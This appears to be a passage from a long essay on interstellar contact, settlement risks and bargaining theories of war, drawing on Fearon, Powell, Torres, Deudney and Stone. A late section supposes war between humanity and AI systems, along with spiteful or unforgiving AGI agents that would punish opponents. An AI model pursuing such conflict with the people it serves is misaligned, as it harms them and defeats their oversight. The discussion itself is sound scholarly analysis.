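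Settlers whom nobody controls may be the closest match. Cortés sailed from Cuba against the governor's orders. When the governor sent a force to arrest him, Cortés captured its commander and recruited most of the soldiers. Raybeck describes a similar case involving Stamford Raffles, a British colonial official who wanted a port at Singapore. Raffles asked London for permission and started building before an answer could arrive. London refused months later, but by then the port was making so much money that Britain eventually kept it.

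Light lag would make such control much harder. Machines might follow their original orders more closely than Cortés did, but the orders would have to anticipate whatever the machines met.

### Mechanisms that probably could not

Disease caused most of the deaths in the Americas after 1492. Hickman and Boatright (2017), in *Stranger danger*, put the loss at up to 90 percent of the Native population. European germs could infect Native Americans because both groups were human. A germ from another biosphere probably couldn't use anything in a human body, and machines carry no germs of their own. But two branches of humanity could still infect each other after living apart for thousands of years.

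Without disease, contact would probably kill fewer people, but conquest might be no harder. Disease explains the population collapse in the Americas better than it explains the fall of the empires there. Indians had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans, yet the British East India Company took over most of India with an army made up mainly of Indian soldiers.

The conquerors also wanted food, farmland, silver and labor. Klaes (2010), in *Rethinking Alien Encounter*, argues that these motives would not bring aliens here. Life on Earth might poison them, robots would be cheaper than slaves, and comets near their own star would have plenty of water. This is a good objection to Hawking's idea of nomads who would cross interstellar space for supplies they could find on the way. It is weaker against the idea of an expanding civilization, which might use the Sun's energy simply because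 it used every star's.

Being the same species both helped and hurt the conquered. Spaniards could tax, convert and marry the people they defeated, which gave them reasons to keep some alive that aliens might not have. Turchin adds that wars between very different cultures more often lead to genocide, because it is easier to treat the enemy as less than human, and aliens really would not be human. But the Moriori and their attackers were close relatives with related languages, so similarity offers little protection when one side is helpless.

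The last difference is the length of the voyage. Ships could reach the Caribbean from Spain in about two months, so a small force that got into trouble could hope for reinforcements. A fleet crossing ten light years at half the speed of light would take 20 years. An attacker that sent self-replicating machines could do without reinforcements, though.

### Critics of the analogy

Ben Finney, an anthropologist who worked with NASA's SETI program in the 1980s, thought most of these cases were the wrong ones to study. He and the historian Jerry Bentley argue in NASA's volume that stories of invasion "do not directly apply" to radio contact, which would involve only ideas. SETI researchers had preferred the happier example of medieval Europe learning from ancient Greek books. Finney and Bentley doubt that example too, because medieval Europeans were culturally close to the Greeks, and Arab, Byzantine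 and Jewish scholars had preserved the knowledge.

Their alternative is the writing of the ancient Maya. Scholars could read its numbers and calendar early on, and some expected the rest to be mostly mathematics and astronomy, but it turned out to be largely about kings and their wars. Nobody could read it properly until researchers used modern Mayan languages as a guide, and an alien message would come without one.

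Finney's point limits what Hawking's analogy can show about a distant radio signal, but ideas can also do harm. Centauri Dreams' *Cultural Diffusion and SETI* (2013) reports a speaker named Lightfoot's example of the Xhosa people of South Africa, who killed their own cattle after misunderstanding missionaries' teachings. A hundred thousand of them began to starve while they waited for a miracle. But ideas weren't the only cause. The killing, in 1856 and 1857, followed a cattle disease from Europe and decades of war with settlers, so it is weak evidence that a message alone could ruin a society.

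In *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, Denning (2006) observes that SETI scientists are more likely than social scientists to rely on a single analogy instead of comparing many cultures. She also argues that we can't learn much about another world from a historical pattern until we know the mechanisms and conditions behind it. For example, a forecast based only on the death toll of the collapse in the Americas would attribute the effects of smallpox to visitors who couldn't spread it.

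According to Hickman and Boatright, Denning has also suggested that people may come to see early modern contacts less negatively because those contacts produced vibrant mixed societies. Hickman and Boatright reply that Tasmanians and other extinct peoples can't dispute this. Aboriginal Tasmanians are not extinct, but the reply has some force, because a valuable later society doesn't undo the harm to those who died.

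Hickman and Boatright compare encounters between related and unrelated species, including modern humans with Neanderthals, and the first Americans with the large animals that disappeared soon after people arrived. Every encounter they compare ended badly for one side. They write "no data" for the case that matters most, two intelligent species with no common ancestry. They add that all their examples involved physical contact between creatures from Earth, and that aliens might have evolved with much less competition.

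Four scholars of Indigenous studies object to how people use these histories. Breakthrough Listen, a large search for alien signals, asked them in 2018 what SETI scientists should know about contact. In *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement* (2021), Atalay, Lempert and colleagues trace the idea of "advanced" civilizations meeting less advanced ones to colonial violence. They write that skill at sending signals doesn't make a society more advanced in anything else. Lempert adds that Western stories about alien invaders assume aliens would behave as Western colonizers did.

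The statement also treats SETI researchers as the newcomers, a role Hawking had given to aliens. It asks them to accept that all life has a right to refuse contact, and to publish their intentions and ethical principles before they detect anything. David Shorter, one of the four, argues that contact is a long phase that begins with watching and listening. In Undark's *Decolonizing the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* (2022), Kim TallBear, another of the four, said that some SETI researchers were dismissive and talked among themselves during the presentation.

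The objection to the word "advanced" is fair, but unequal weapons and ships still had an effect. The statement itself uses history as evidence, citing the disease and death that followed almost every European contact in the Americas. Its demand for consent is hard to apply to a radio telescope, which can't infect or invade anyone, but applies much better to future human settlers, who could be the stronger side when they reach an inhabited world. India's policy on North Sentinel shows that a strong society can decide to leave a weak one alone, while Brazil's trouble with miners shows that the strong society also has to keep its own people out.

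### Meetings between equals

Most of these cases involve a strong society meeting a weak one, so they are more relevant to a young civilization on one planet than to two mature ones. If technology has a ceiling, two expanding civilizations could meet with similar weapons and similar resources near the border. Neither would be in the position of the Aztecs or the Moriori, who could not strike the invaders' homeland.

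Japan's first contact with Europe was more equal. The Portuguese traders who arrived in 1543 had guns and better ships, but Japan had large armies, and its smiths soon learned to make guns. Trade and Christian missions followed. By 1639, according to Raybeck, Japan's rulers had banned Christianity and expelled all Europeans except the Dutch, whom they confined to an artificial island. Two centuries later, Perry could force Japan to open its ports because the Americans had industrialized and could build far better ships and guns.

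Even Japan in 1639 is an imperfect model for two mature civilizations, because neither Japan nor Portugal could have destroyed the other's homeland. The Cold War, which Korhonen uses for comparison, is closer in that respect, but the United States and the Soviet Union could exchange messages within hours, whereas messages between stars would take years.

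## Conflict among humanity's own descendants

If other expanding civilizations are as far away as Hanson and colleagues estimate, any war between neighboring stars will be between settlements that came from Earth. The settlers would share a history, but the time signals take to travel between stars would make them hard to govern from one place, and separation would let their bodies, minds and values diverge.

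### How far one government could reach

In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023), the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's conclusion, drawn from the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can hold only territory that messages can reach within about three months and an army within about six. A radio signal covers a quarter of a light year in three months, about a seventeenth of the way to Proxima Centauri. An army moving at a tenth of light speed would cover about 3,200 AU in six months, roughly a hundred times Neptune's distance from the Sun. Under this limit, one government could rule all the planets of the solar system, but no settlement around another star.

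Governments can sometimes rule despite long communication delays. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, although for much of that time a letter from Madrid could take over a year. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, thinks people with much longer lives could cope with delays of years or decades. But rule at such distances depends on faraway officials choosing to obey, which becomes less likely as their values change.

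### Torres's case for delay

Torres, the philosopher who thinks humanity should not expand, made the argument in the journal *Futures* in 2018 and summarized it in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). It assumes that no other civilization is able to settle the universe, and it runs as follows:

1. Settlers in different places will become different species. Natural selection would do this slowly, but technology that alters bodies and brains could do it fast. Languages, religions and political systems will diverge too.
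2. Such different species will not trust each other. Some may doubt that others are conscious, and so see nothing wrong in harming them. Each will build defenses that look to its neighbors like preparations for an attack.
3. No common government can keep the peace, because help would take decades or longer to arrive.
4. Fear of retaliation can't keep the peace either. With perhaps billions of species, a victim couldn't tell who had attacked it, and defenses have often lagged behind new weapons.
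5. Even a peaceful species therefore has a reason to strike before its neighbor does.

Torres infers that settling space would probably lead to war and suffering on a vast scale, and writes of colonization that "the longer the delay, the better". The philosopher John Danaher, who quotes this line in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), argues that if peace requires a common government and nobody can build one, it follows only that a catastrophic war is possible. Torres moves from this possibility to delay by using the maximin rule, under which we choose the option with the least bad worst case. Danaher objects that many everyday activities would also call for extreme caution if we took every remote possibility this seriously.

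Danaher also expects isolation to make war less likely, because colonies 200 light years apart would not compete for resources and would have little reason to care about each other. That would remove greed as a motive, but not the fear of being attacked first, which drives a Hobbesian trap. Distance would reduce that fear only if it also made attacks likely to fail.

Ćirković argues that aggression comes from natural selection, so beings who no longer evolve that way would leave it behind. He accepts that they could still have conflicting goals, but thinks it is up to Torres to show that these would lead to war. This answers the prediction of aggression better than that of mistrust, since beings without aggressive instincts could still mistrust each other.

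Ćirković's points about logistics are stronger. Invaders would face a well-supplied defender who could destroy whatever they had come to take. Even if people had settled 99 percent of the galaxy's stars, at least a billion would still be unsettled, so plunder would rarely be worthwhile. But a frightened civilization wants to destroy its neighbor rather than rob it, and the defender's advantage is smallest between neighboring stars. Ćirković also calculates that a weapon able to pull the Milky Way's stars apart would need the energy in more than 3,000 Suns' worth of matter. Such a weapon is far-fetched, as he says, but an attacker could kill a galaxy's inhabitants without moving its stars.

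Ćirković adds that people will alter their bodies and minds on Earth too, where enemies are much closer together. If diversity leads to war, Torres's reasoning would also justify suppressing diversity on Earth, a conclusion Ćirković finds repugnant. This reply shows that divergence isn't a special danger of space. It doesn't address the lack of a common government, because people on one planet can at least live under the same laws.

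The premise about government is therefore the strongest, though only between stars. Living settlers are likely to diverge, but machines could carry exact copies of their original goals. As with Gwern's anonymous attackers, the culprit is hard to identify only when there are many suspects. The inference that war is probable is the weakest step, because it depends on how much each side fears an attack, which Torres does not estimate. The case for delay based on distance would also apply equally well in a million years, because the stars will not get any closer.

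### Deudney's warning about the solar system

The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects conflict within the solar system. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that humanity should give up settling Mars and the asteroids for "at least the next several centuries", while continuing with science missions and satellites that protect Earth. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford, in a 2022 review of the book, agrees that ungoverned expansion would be dangerous but wants to govern it rather than postpone it.

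Deudney names six dangers. The replies in this table are Gottlieb's, except the one about federal government, which is Crawford's.

| Deudney's term | How settlement would add to the danger | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Malefic geopolitics | Worlds with different interests go to war | A federal government could include settlements from the start |
| Natural threat amplification | Anyone who can deflect an asteroid can also aim one at Earth | Launch sites across the solar system could stop more asteroids |
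| Restraint reversal | Settlers drop limits on dangerous technology, such as superintelligent AI | Such AI threatens settlers too, and will probably exist before they leave |
| Hierarchy enablement | Settlement encourages totalitarian rule | Earth's idea of freedom may be the wrong standard for life in space |
| Alien generation | Settlers become new and possibly hostile species | People will modify themselves on Earth anyway |
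| Monster multiplication | New technology brings dangers nobody foresaw | Lives in failed settlements may still be worth living |

The reply about asteroids is weak. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate of about one in 100 million a year for the risk that a large asteroid wipes out humanity. That is 3 in a million over three centuries, so better protection could reduce the risk only slightly. If settlement created even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a deliberate strike that killed everyone, it would do more harm than good on this count. Crawford accepts that, without government in space, someone is more likely to aim a large asteroid at Earth in the next few centuries than one is to arrive naturally.

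Fast ships are another possible weapon. A space shuttle of about 100 tons moving at a tenth of light speed would carry roughly 11 gigatons of energy, more than all the world's nuclear weapons combined. The engineer Kenneth Roy, in a 2020 review of *Dark Skies*, calls such a shuttle a "planet killer". That is an exaggeration, since the impact that killed the dinosaurs released thousands of times as much energy, but Roy is right to ask how Earth could protect itself from one deranged person in control of a starship.

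Deudney also worries about biological weapons, because the risk of dying from one's own germ discourages anyone from releasing one that kills all humans, but this restraint disappears once the two sides are different species. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023) replies that the danger isn't new, since smallpox devastated the Americas even though both sides were human, and that it depends more on how quickly people develop defenses.

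The argument for these dangers rests on Deudney's claim that a world government on a lone Earth could stay mild because it would have no outside enemies, whereas one among many worlds would have to arm itself. He considers a federation of planets impractical and points to the failure of plans for a federal British Empire. In *Brightening the Skies* (2022), Crawford answers that people will need a federal world government to deal with problems on Earth in any case, and that if they can build one, they can extend it into space. Messages can now cross the whole solar system faster than they could cross the thirteen American states in 1787.

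Crawford's plan is reasonable for the solar system, which lies within Kohler's limits, but offers little for other stars. It also shows how Deudney's argument differs from Torres's. Deudney mainly objects that human institutions are too weak. Institutions can improve, so the delay he proposes could end.

### Whether one settlement could destroy all the others

Settlements could endanger each other without being at war. Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that as settlements multiply, one will almost inevitably destroy the rest. Vacuum decay is the clearest example of such a threat because nobody could stop it once it began. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end enormous suffering somewhere in the galaxy.

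If each of N star systems has an independent chance p of causing such a disaster in a given century, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Chance per system per century | 1,000 systems | 1 million systems | 1 billion systems | 100 billion systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
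| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Even if each system had only a one in a trillion chance per century of causing the disaster, a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would more likely than not suffer it within about 700 years. To keep the total risk to 1 percent a century, each system would have to keep its own risk to one in ten trillion per century.

A few settlements are still much safer than one. Ord, commenting on Stone's post, imagined planets that each have, per century, a 10 percent chance of destroying themselves and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone, with survivors able to resettle lost planets. The risk to the whole civilization is then 10 percent a century with one planet and 1 percent with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about 7 in a million, and rises to 63 percent with a million planets. With these invented figures, humanity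 would have to settle more than 100,000 planets before it was in more danger than on one.

The main objection is that physics may not allow such a disaster. Stone gives vacuum decay a 50 percent chance of being possible, based on a survey. Finnveden pointed out that the survey's figure was for decay being possible in principle, and that the survey gave a much lower chance that anybody could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything physics permits. Finnveden's counterexample was a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, which physicists can describe but nobody could make, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter.

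The settlements' risks are not independent, because if nobody can trigger vacuum decay, p is zero for all of them. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it can be triggered should therefore put the total risk from it at no more than 10 percent, however many settlements there are.

Stone lists nine other dangers, including self-replicating machines, hostile superintelligence and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. If the ten dangers are independent, Stone's guesses at their probabilities imply a 99.6 percent chance that at least one is real and could end a galactic civilization. But civilizations might be able to fight off self-replicating machines, superintelligence and aliens. Finnveden expects they could, because he leans toward thinking that defense has the advantage. Without those three dangers, the figure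 falls to 74 percent and depends largely on speculative physics. Stone has since said that "probably" in the title means just over 50 percent. That fits the evidence better than "inevitable", though it may still be too high.

### Rules that travel with the settlers

Stone's critics also doubt that settlers would be free to do as they liked. Finnveden expects AI monitors to travel with them and stop them from doing anything forbidden. This would get around Torres's objection to a common government, because the monitors wouldn't have to wait for orders from home. Ord would bind all settlements to a constitution that forbids attacks, advanced weapons and improper seizures of territory. He also suggests limiting what settlements can do, for example by having people live in virtual worlds where they can't affect anything outside.

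Stone wants an authority that spreads at least as fast as the settlers and that nobody can overthrow. It would have to know every way that people could cause a disaster, detect anyone doing so, be able to stop them, and extend its rules to any new alien civilization. Stone admits that this comes close to describing God, and would ban interstellar travel until the problem is solved. Kovic (2021) also wants rules in place before people settle space, but doubts that governments will agree on them in time.

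The same formula applies to the enforcers. If they fail independently and the galaxy has billions of them, their failure rate must be extremely low. If they are exact copies, a single flaw could disable or corrupt all of them. An authority that nobody can overthrow could also make a tyranny permanent. Roy fears that a world government like North Korea's would have no outside enemy to restrain it, and suggests that independent colonies might restrain it, although their independence is what worries Torres and Stone.

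Hanson expects a struggle over this question. In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he predicts that a strong world government will probably form over the next few centuries to manage problems such as economic competition, overpopulation and changing values. Its leaders would then see that distant colonies could ignore their rules, outcompete industries at home and lower the leaders' status. They would be tempted to ban settlement beyond the distance they could control, and those who wanted to expand would try to leave. A ban would make the civilization weak if it ever met an expanding one, but Hanson thinks a danger perhaps a billion years away would have little influence on the decision.

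The ban fails if even one group of rebels escapes it for good. If the rebels have a 1 percent chance of doing so in any century, they are more likely than not to succeed within 7,000 years. Enforcing the ban could itself cause a war, because an authority that hunts escaped settlers gives them a reason to hide and arm themselves.

Whether the authority could catch the settlers depends on how fast they travel. Settlers moving at 1 percent of light speed would take 1,000 years to reach a star 10 light years away, so a ship at half light speed could leave 970 years after them and still arrive first. If the settlers travelled at 99 percent of light speed, a pursuer would have to leave within 37 days to arrive before them.

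## Why civilizations might fail to reach a bargain

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be some division that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is that people who know this still fight. The lack of a common government, on which Torres's argument relies, explains why nobody would stop two civilizations from fighting, but not why they would choose to fight when a deal would leave both better off.

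### The bargaining range

Suppose civilizations A and B dispute a territory with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both prefer peace if A's share, x, satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

The divisions that satisfy this condition make up the bargaining range. If p = 0.5 and each side would lose 0.1 to the war's destruction, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The range is 0.2 wide, equal to the total the war would destroy. If A were stronger, with p = 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, so A would get more but a deal would still exist.

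The width of the bargaining range depends on the cost of war relative to what a side could win. Where defense dominates, attackers use many resources for small gains, so the range is wide. If war cost each side 0.4 of the value at stake, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.9 when p = 0.5, and most existing borders would lie inside it. This supports Wiblin's expectation of a stable patchwork of galaxies.

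In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) calls a side dissatisfied if it would get more from war than it already has. If A held only 0.3 in the first example, it would gain by fighting, because its expected payoff from war is 0.4. But B could avoid war by handing over slightly more than 0.1, and would lose much less that way than by fighting. Explaining a war therefore requires finding out what prevents such a deal.

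### Large first-strike advantages

Some deals fail because one side will later have reason to break them and can't bind itself now. This is a commitment problem, and a large advantage in striking first can create one. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p_s its chance if B does. A will leave B alone only if its share is at least p_f − c_A, and B will leave A alone only if A's share is at most p_s + c_B. No division satisfies both conditions if

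p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

The table shows what happens when the two sides are equally strong and war costs each of them 0.1.

| Chance of winning for whoever strikes first | Least that each side will accept | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 only |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | None |

In the last row, the two sides together need 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. An even split would give each side 0.5, and a war in which both attacked at once would give each 0.4. Both would prefer the split to that war, but either could get 0.55 by breaking it. In a Hobbesian trap, by contrast, a side that was sure of its neighbor's peaceful intentions would hold back.

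Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot each other in the back. Repeated dealings often make people cooperate, because a cheat loses the benefits of future cooperation. They don't help the gunslingers, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often close the bargaining range completely. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks a smaller advantage more often contributes to war by narrowing the range, which makes other problems harder to overcome.

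The advantage of striking first should be small between galaxies, because each civilization would be widely dispersed. It could be larger between neighboring stars if the attacker used fast projectiles, although these can't stop weapons already in flight. The more destructive a war would be, the larger this advantage must be to rule out a bargain. For example, if each side would lose the equivalent of 30 percent of the disputed resources by fighting, the advantage would rule out a bargain only if whichever side struck first had a better than 80 percent chance of winning.

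### Rapid shifts in power

A deal can also fail because one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose the territory yields resources worth 1 in each of ten periods. In the first period A and B are equally strong, but from the second period on, A would be sure to win a war. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 per period, as before.

If B fights at once, it can expect 0.4 in each of the ten periods, or 4 in total. If it waits, A will accept no less than 0.9 per period, because it could get that much by fighting. B can then get at most 0.1 in each of the last nine periods. Even if A gives B everything in the first period, B's total is

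1 + (9 × 0.1) = 1.9.

B therefore fights, although an even split throughout would have given each side 5. A would promise the even split to avoid the war, but B knows that A would have no reason to keep the promise once A was stronger. B fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later and, as Fearon points out, it can have this motive even if it doesn't fear an attack.

In this example, B has to fight if A's chance of winning will jump from 50 percent to more than about 77 percent. If the future were much longer than ten periods, a jump to just over 70 percent would be enough. Powell's general rule is that war follows when power shifts by more than the value that peace would save. He shows that first-strike advantages work the same way, because a side that decides not to attack gives the advantage to its opponent.

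A gradual shift is less dangerous. Suppose B's chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points per period, from 50 percent in the first to 5 percent in the last. A can keep the peace by giving B 0.85 in the first period, 0.75 in the second, and so on down to 0.15 in the eighth. Each amount makes up for what B loses by waiting another period to fight. B gets 4 in total, as much as it could expect from war, and A gets 6.

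These payments work because the shift in power takes up most of the time that matters to the two sides, which might not be true between interstellar civilizations. If a young civilization needed 10,000 years to catch up with an old neighbor, and both cared about resources that would last 10 billion years, the neighbor could collect only a millionth of the total before it lost its advantage. A shift that seems slow to humans could therefore be far too fast for the two sides to reach a bargain.

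A ceiling on technology would remove much of this danger between mature civilizations. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* quotes the political scientist Jack Levy's view that the motive for preventive war is much weaker if the challenger's potential for growth is limited. But a ceiling doesn't protect a young civilization that is still far below it. Suppose an old civilization would almost certainly win today but would have only an even chance once the newcomer caught up. Fighting now is worth nearly 0.9 per period to the old civilization, while a later peace is worth at most 0.6. The old civilization also has to know that the ceiling exists. If it suspects that important weapons remain undiscovered, it may fear even an equal.

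Light lag can make a preventive attack come too late. If a civilization saw a threat 100 light years away and sent a fleet at half the speed of light, its information would be 100 years old at launch and the trip would take another 200 years. The enemy would therefore have had 300 years to grow by the time the fleet arrived.

A bargain can fail because the deal itself would shift the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and war followed. According to Powell, later work by Fearon shows that such disputes need not lead to war if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fifth of the total value, and the side making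 concessions has the upper hand in the bargaining, a single concession must change those odds by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. One star system among billions would rarely matter that much, though a foothold in the rival's home system might, because weapons launched from it could arrive within minutes.

These models treat each civilization as a single actor, which is doubtful for one spread over many stars. Powell shows that a ruling faction may want a war that would leave its own side as a whole worse off. Suppose the faction gets 80 percent of A's resources while in power and 20 percent otherwise. It has a 50 percent chance of keeping power in peacetime and a 90 percent chance after a victory. If A has a 90 percent chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of the territory, the faction can expect about 60 percent of the original total from fighting, but only 50 percent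 from peace even if B gave up everything. Leaders of a frontier settlement far from their home world's control could be in this position.

### Very long horizons

Patience usually helps cooperation, but it can also make the losses from war seem small. If a war ruined everything for a million years and both sides then recovered completely, civilizations that expected to last 10 billion years would lose only 0.01 percent of their expected future. If they were equally strong, the bargaining range would run from 0.49995 to 0.50005, so even a tiny first-strike advantage would close it. Permanent losses, such as burned fuel or galaxies that move out of reach during the war, would keep the range wider.

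Defense has to continue for as long as the threat does. Powell shows that a patient side may prefer war if the lasting burden of arms is greater than the lasting damage from fighting. Suppose that two equal sides each spend 0.12 of the total resources on deterring the other forever. Peace leaves each with 0.38. A war that permanently destroyed 0.2 would leave the winner with 0.8 and no need for defenses. Each side has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.4 on average. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

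Millidge's dispersed defenders would bear a burden of this kind, because scattering permanently slows their communication. But a civilization with several neighbors would have to keep most of its defenses after defeating one of them, so the war would reduce its burden much less than in the example with two sides.

### Hidden strength and false claims

Both sides may also have trouble finding the bargaining range. If A and B each believe that they have a 70 percent chance of winning, and war costs each of them 0.1 of the value at stake, each will demand at least 0.6 of it, so no division will satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know. Fearon argues that they often can't, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or willingness to fight to get a better deal.

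For example, suppose the two sides are equally strong and A makes B a final offer. A doesn't know whether B is resolute, with a war cost of 0.1, or reluctant, with a cost of 0.3. A resolute B will let A have up to 0.6, and a reluctant one up to 0.8. If A asks for 0.6, B accepts either way. If A asks for 0.8, a reluctant B accepts but a resolute one fights, which leaves A with an expected 0.4. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is reluctant, asking for 0.8 is worth

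(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.64.

That is more than 0.6, so A makes the larger demand and accepts a 40 percent risk of war. A resolute B can't prevent this by declaring that it will fight, since a reluctant B would say the same. But hidden information doesn't make war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

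A side may also need to hide its real strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a plan to exploit them. The Russians would have had no reason to believe mere boasts, and explaining the plan could have ruined it.

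This difficulty would be extreme for civilizations in space. The safest second-strike force is one the enemy can't find, such as idle factories on obscure orbits, but then the enemy can't tell how large it is. Revealing it to an enemy light years away would make it a target. A ceiling on technology would help somewhat, because each side would know the best weapons the other could have. But neither would know how many weapons the other had or how much it minded losing a war.

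Fighting normally gives each side better information. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's abilities well. But between stars 10 light years apart, an attacker would wait at least 20 years to see what its first shots had done, so a war that began by mistake could last a long time. Better information doesn't always bring peace, though. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

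Actions are also easy to misread. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) models two sides that may each be hostile or peaceful and that sometimes mistake a peaceful act for an attack. Suppose 5 percent of civilizations are hostile and a peaceful act looks hostile 5 percent of the time. A civilization that sees an apparently hostile act should raise its estimate that the other side is hostile from 5 to 51 percent. In the paper's model of repeated dealings, one such mistake can start a long or even permanent conflict, because the side that acted peacefully doesn't know what the other side saw. If the two are 100 light years apart, the peaceful side would first see the reaction 200 years after its own act, and might well take it for unprovoked aggression.

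### Goods that a party will not divide

Two sides may struggle to reach a bargain if they want something that they can't split. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute about which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon accepts that indivisible goods could explain a war in principle, but he doubts that many goods are indivisible by nature. The sides can usually make payments, trade one issue for another or take turns. They can also use a lottery, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts.

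Powell argues that disputes over indivisible goods are really a commitment problem. If two equal sides fight over a sacred site worth 1, each can expect 0.4 after the damage from fighting. If they toss a coin for it, each can expect 0.5. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still expect 0.4 from fighting, so it has reason to break the agreement. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a more elaborate lottery in which the two sides run a simulation of the war that both trust and give the prize to the simulated winner, but the loser would have the same reason to break the agreement.

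Energy and matter are easy to divide, so the hardest disputes in space may be moral ones. A civilization that believed its neighbor was torturing billions of minds might refuse to accept half as many victims, and might find it just as repugnant to let a coin toss decide whether the practice continued. Powell mentions research by Stacie Goddard suggesting that territory can come to seem indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims. Over thousands of years, a moral dispute could come to seem indivisible in the same way. Still, the neighbor might stop the practice in return for territory, so a moral objection doesn't by itself rule out a deal.

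Fearon's argument fails if one side doesn't regard war as a loss. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) describe a spiteful agent, which wants to harm the other side, and an unforgiving one, which would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything but its preferred deal. Suppose A and B are equally strong and war costs each of them 0.1, but A values the harm to B at 0.3. A will then demand at least 0.7, while B will give up at most 0.6. Clifton and colleagues think agents for whom war is no loss are quite unlikely. Milder spite is more plausible, and it would narrow the range of deals both sides would accept.

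### What research on AI conflict adds

Several researchers have applied Fearon's theory to conflicts involving advanced AI systems. Two expanding civilizations might first meet through such systems. Clifton expects AI systems to differ from human governments in how well they can make binding promises, change themselves or build successors, and predict one another. If two AI systems could show each other how they make decisions, they might solve problems that human diplomats can't.

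Clifton and colleagues give reasons why even very capable systems might fight. Early systems may become able to start a destructive war before they can prove their intentions, or may fall behind a rival if they take the time to make themselves easier to inspect. Mature civilizations might overcome those problems but still be limited by computation. A vast civilization's willingness to fight could depend on so many things that an outsider could discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. The outsider would also have to check that the information it received was genuine. Partial progress could even make matters worse, since a system that can bind itself to keep a peace treaty can also bind itself to carry out a threat.

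Goldstein thinks humanity and AI systems with roughly human abilities could easily disagree about who would win a war between them, because they would have new weapons, no earlier wars to learn from and different ways of analyzing evidence. The same would be true of a first meeting with aliens. His argument about shifting power applies less well to aliens. Goldstein expects AI to improve quickly, perhaps in sudden jumps, so humans couldn't trust a deal that a much stronger AI would later want to change. Two civilizations that had both reached the limits of technology wouldn't have this problem.

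Goldstein also explains why a war might be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies have sometimes kept to unspoken rules, such as sparing cities or not using poison gas, because each side had something similar to protect. An AI or an alien civilization might have no cities or civilians. In his example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. If one side fights without limits and the other shows restraint, the first gets 0.3 and the second gets nothing. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Strangers who have never agreed on any rules are unlikely to be that confident.

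## What a negotiated division could look like

### Borders

When war is destructive, many possible borders would leave both sides better off than fighting. The two sides still have to agree on one, and messages across hundreds of millions of light years are too slow for haggling. Schelling noticed that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whatever option stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. When he asked people where they would meet someone in New York without having arranged a place, many chose Grand Central Terminal.

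The surface where two expansions meet stands out as a border in the same way. Each side already holds the space behind it when the frontiers touch. Any other border would require one side to hand over settled galaxies, and a side that gave way once might seem likely to do so again. A simple rule would be enough for the few galaxies that both sides reach at about the same time. For example, each galaxy could go to the civilization whose side of the border contains its center. Settlers could bring that rule from home and apply it without sending a message, but it would work only if the other civilization had thought of it too.

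In his Foresight Institute talk *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Sandberg lists four things that would prevent war at such a border: a flat border, nearly equal technology, an advantage for the defender, and scorched earth (destroying what one is about to lose).

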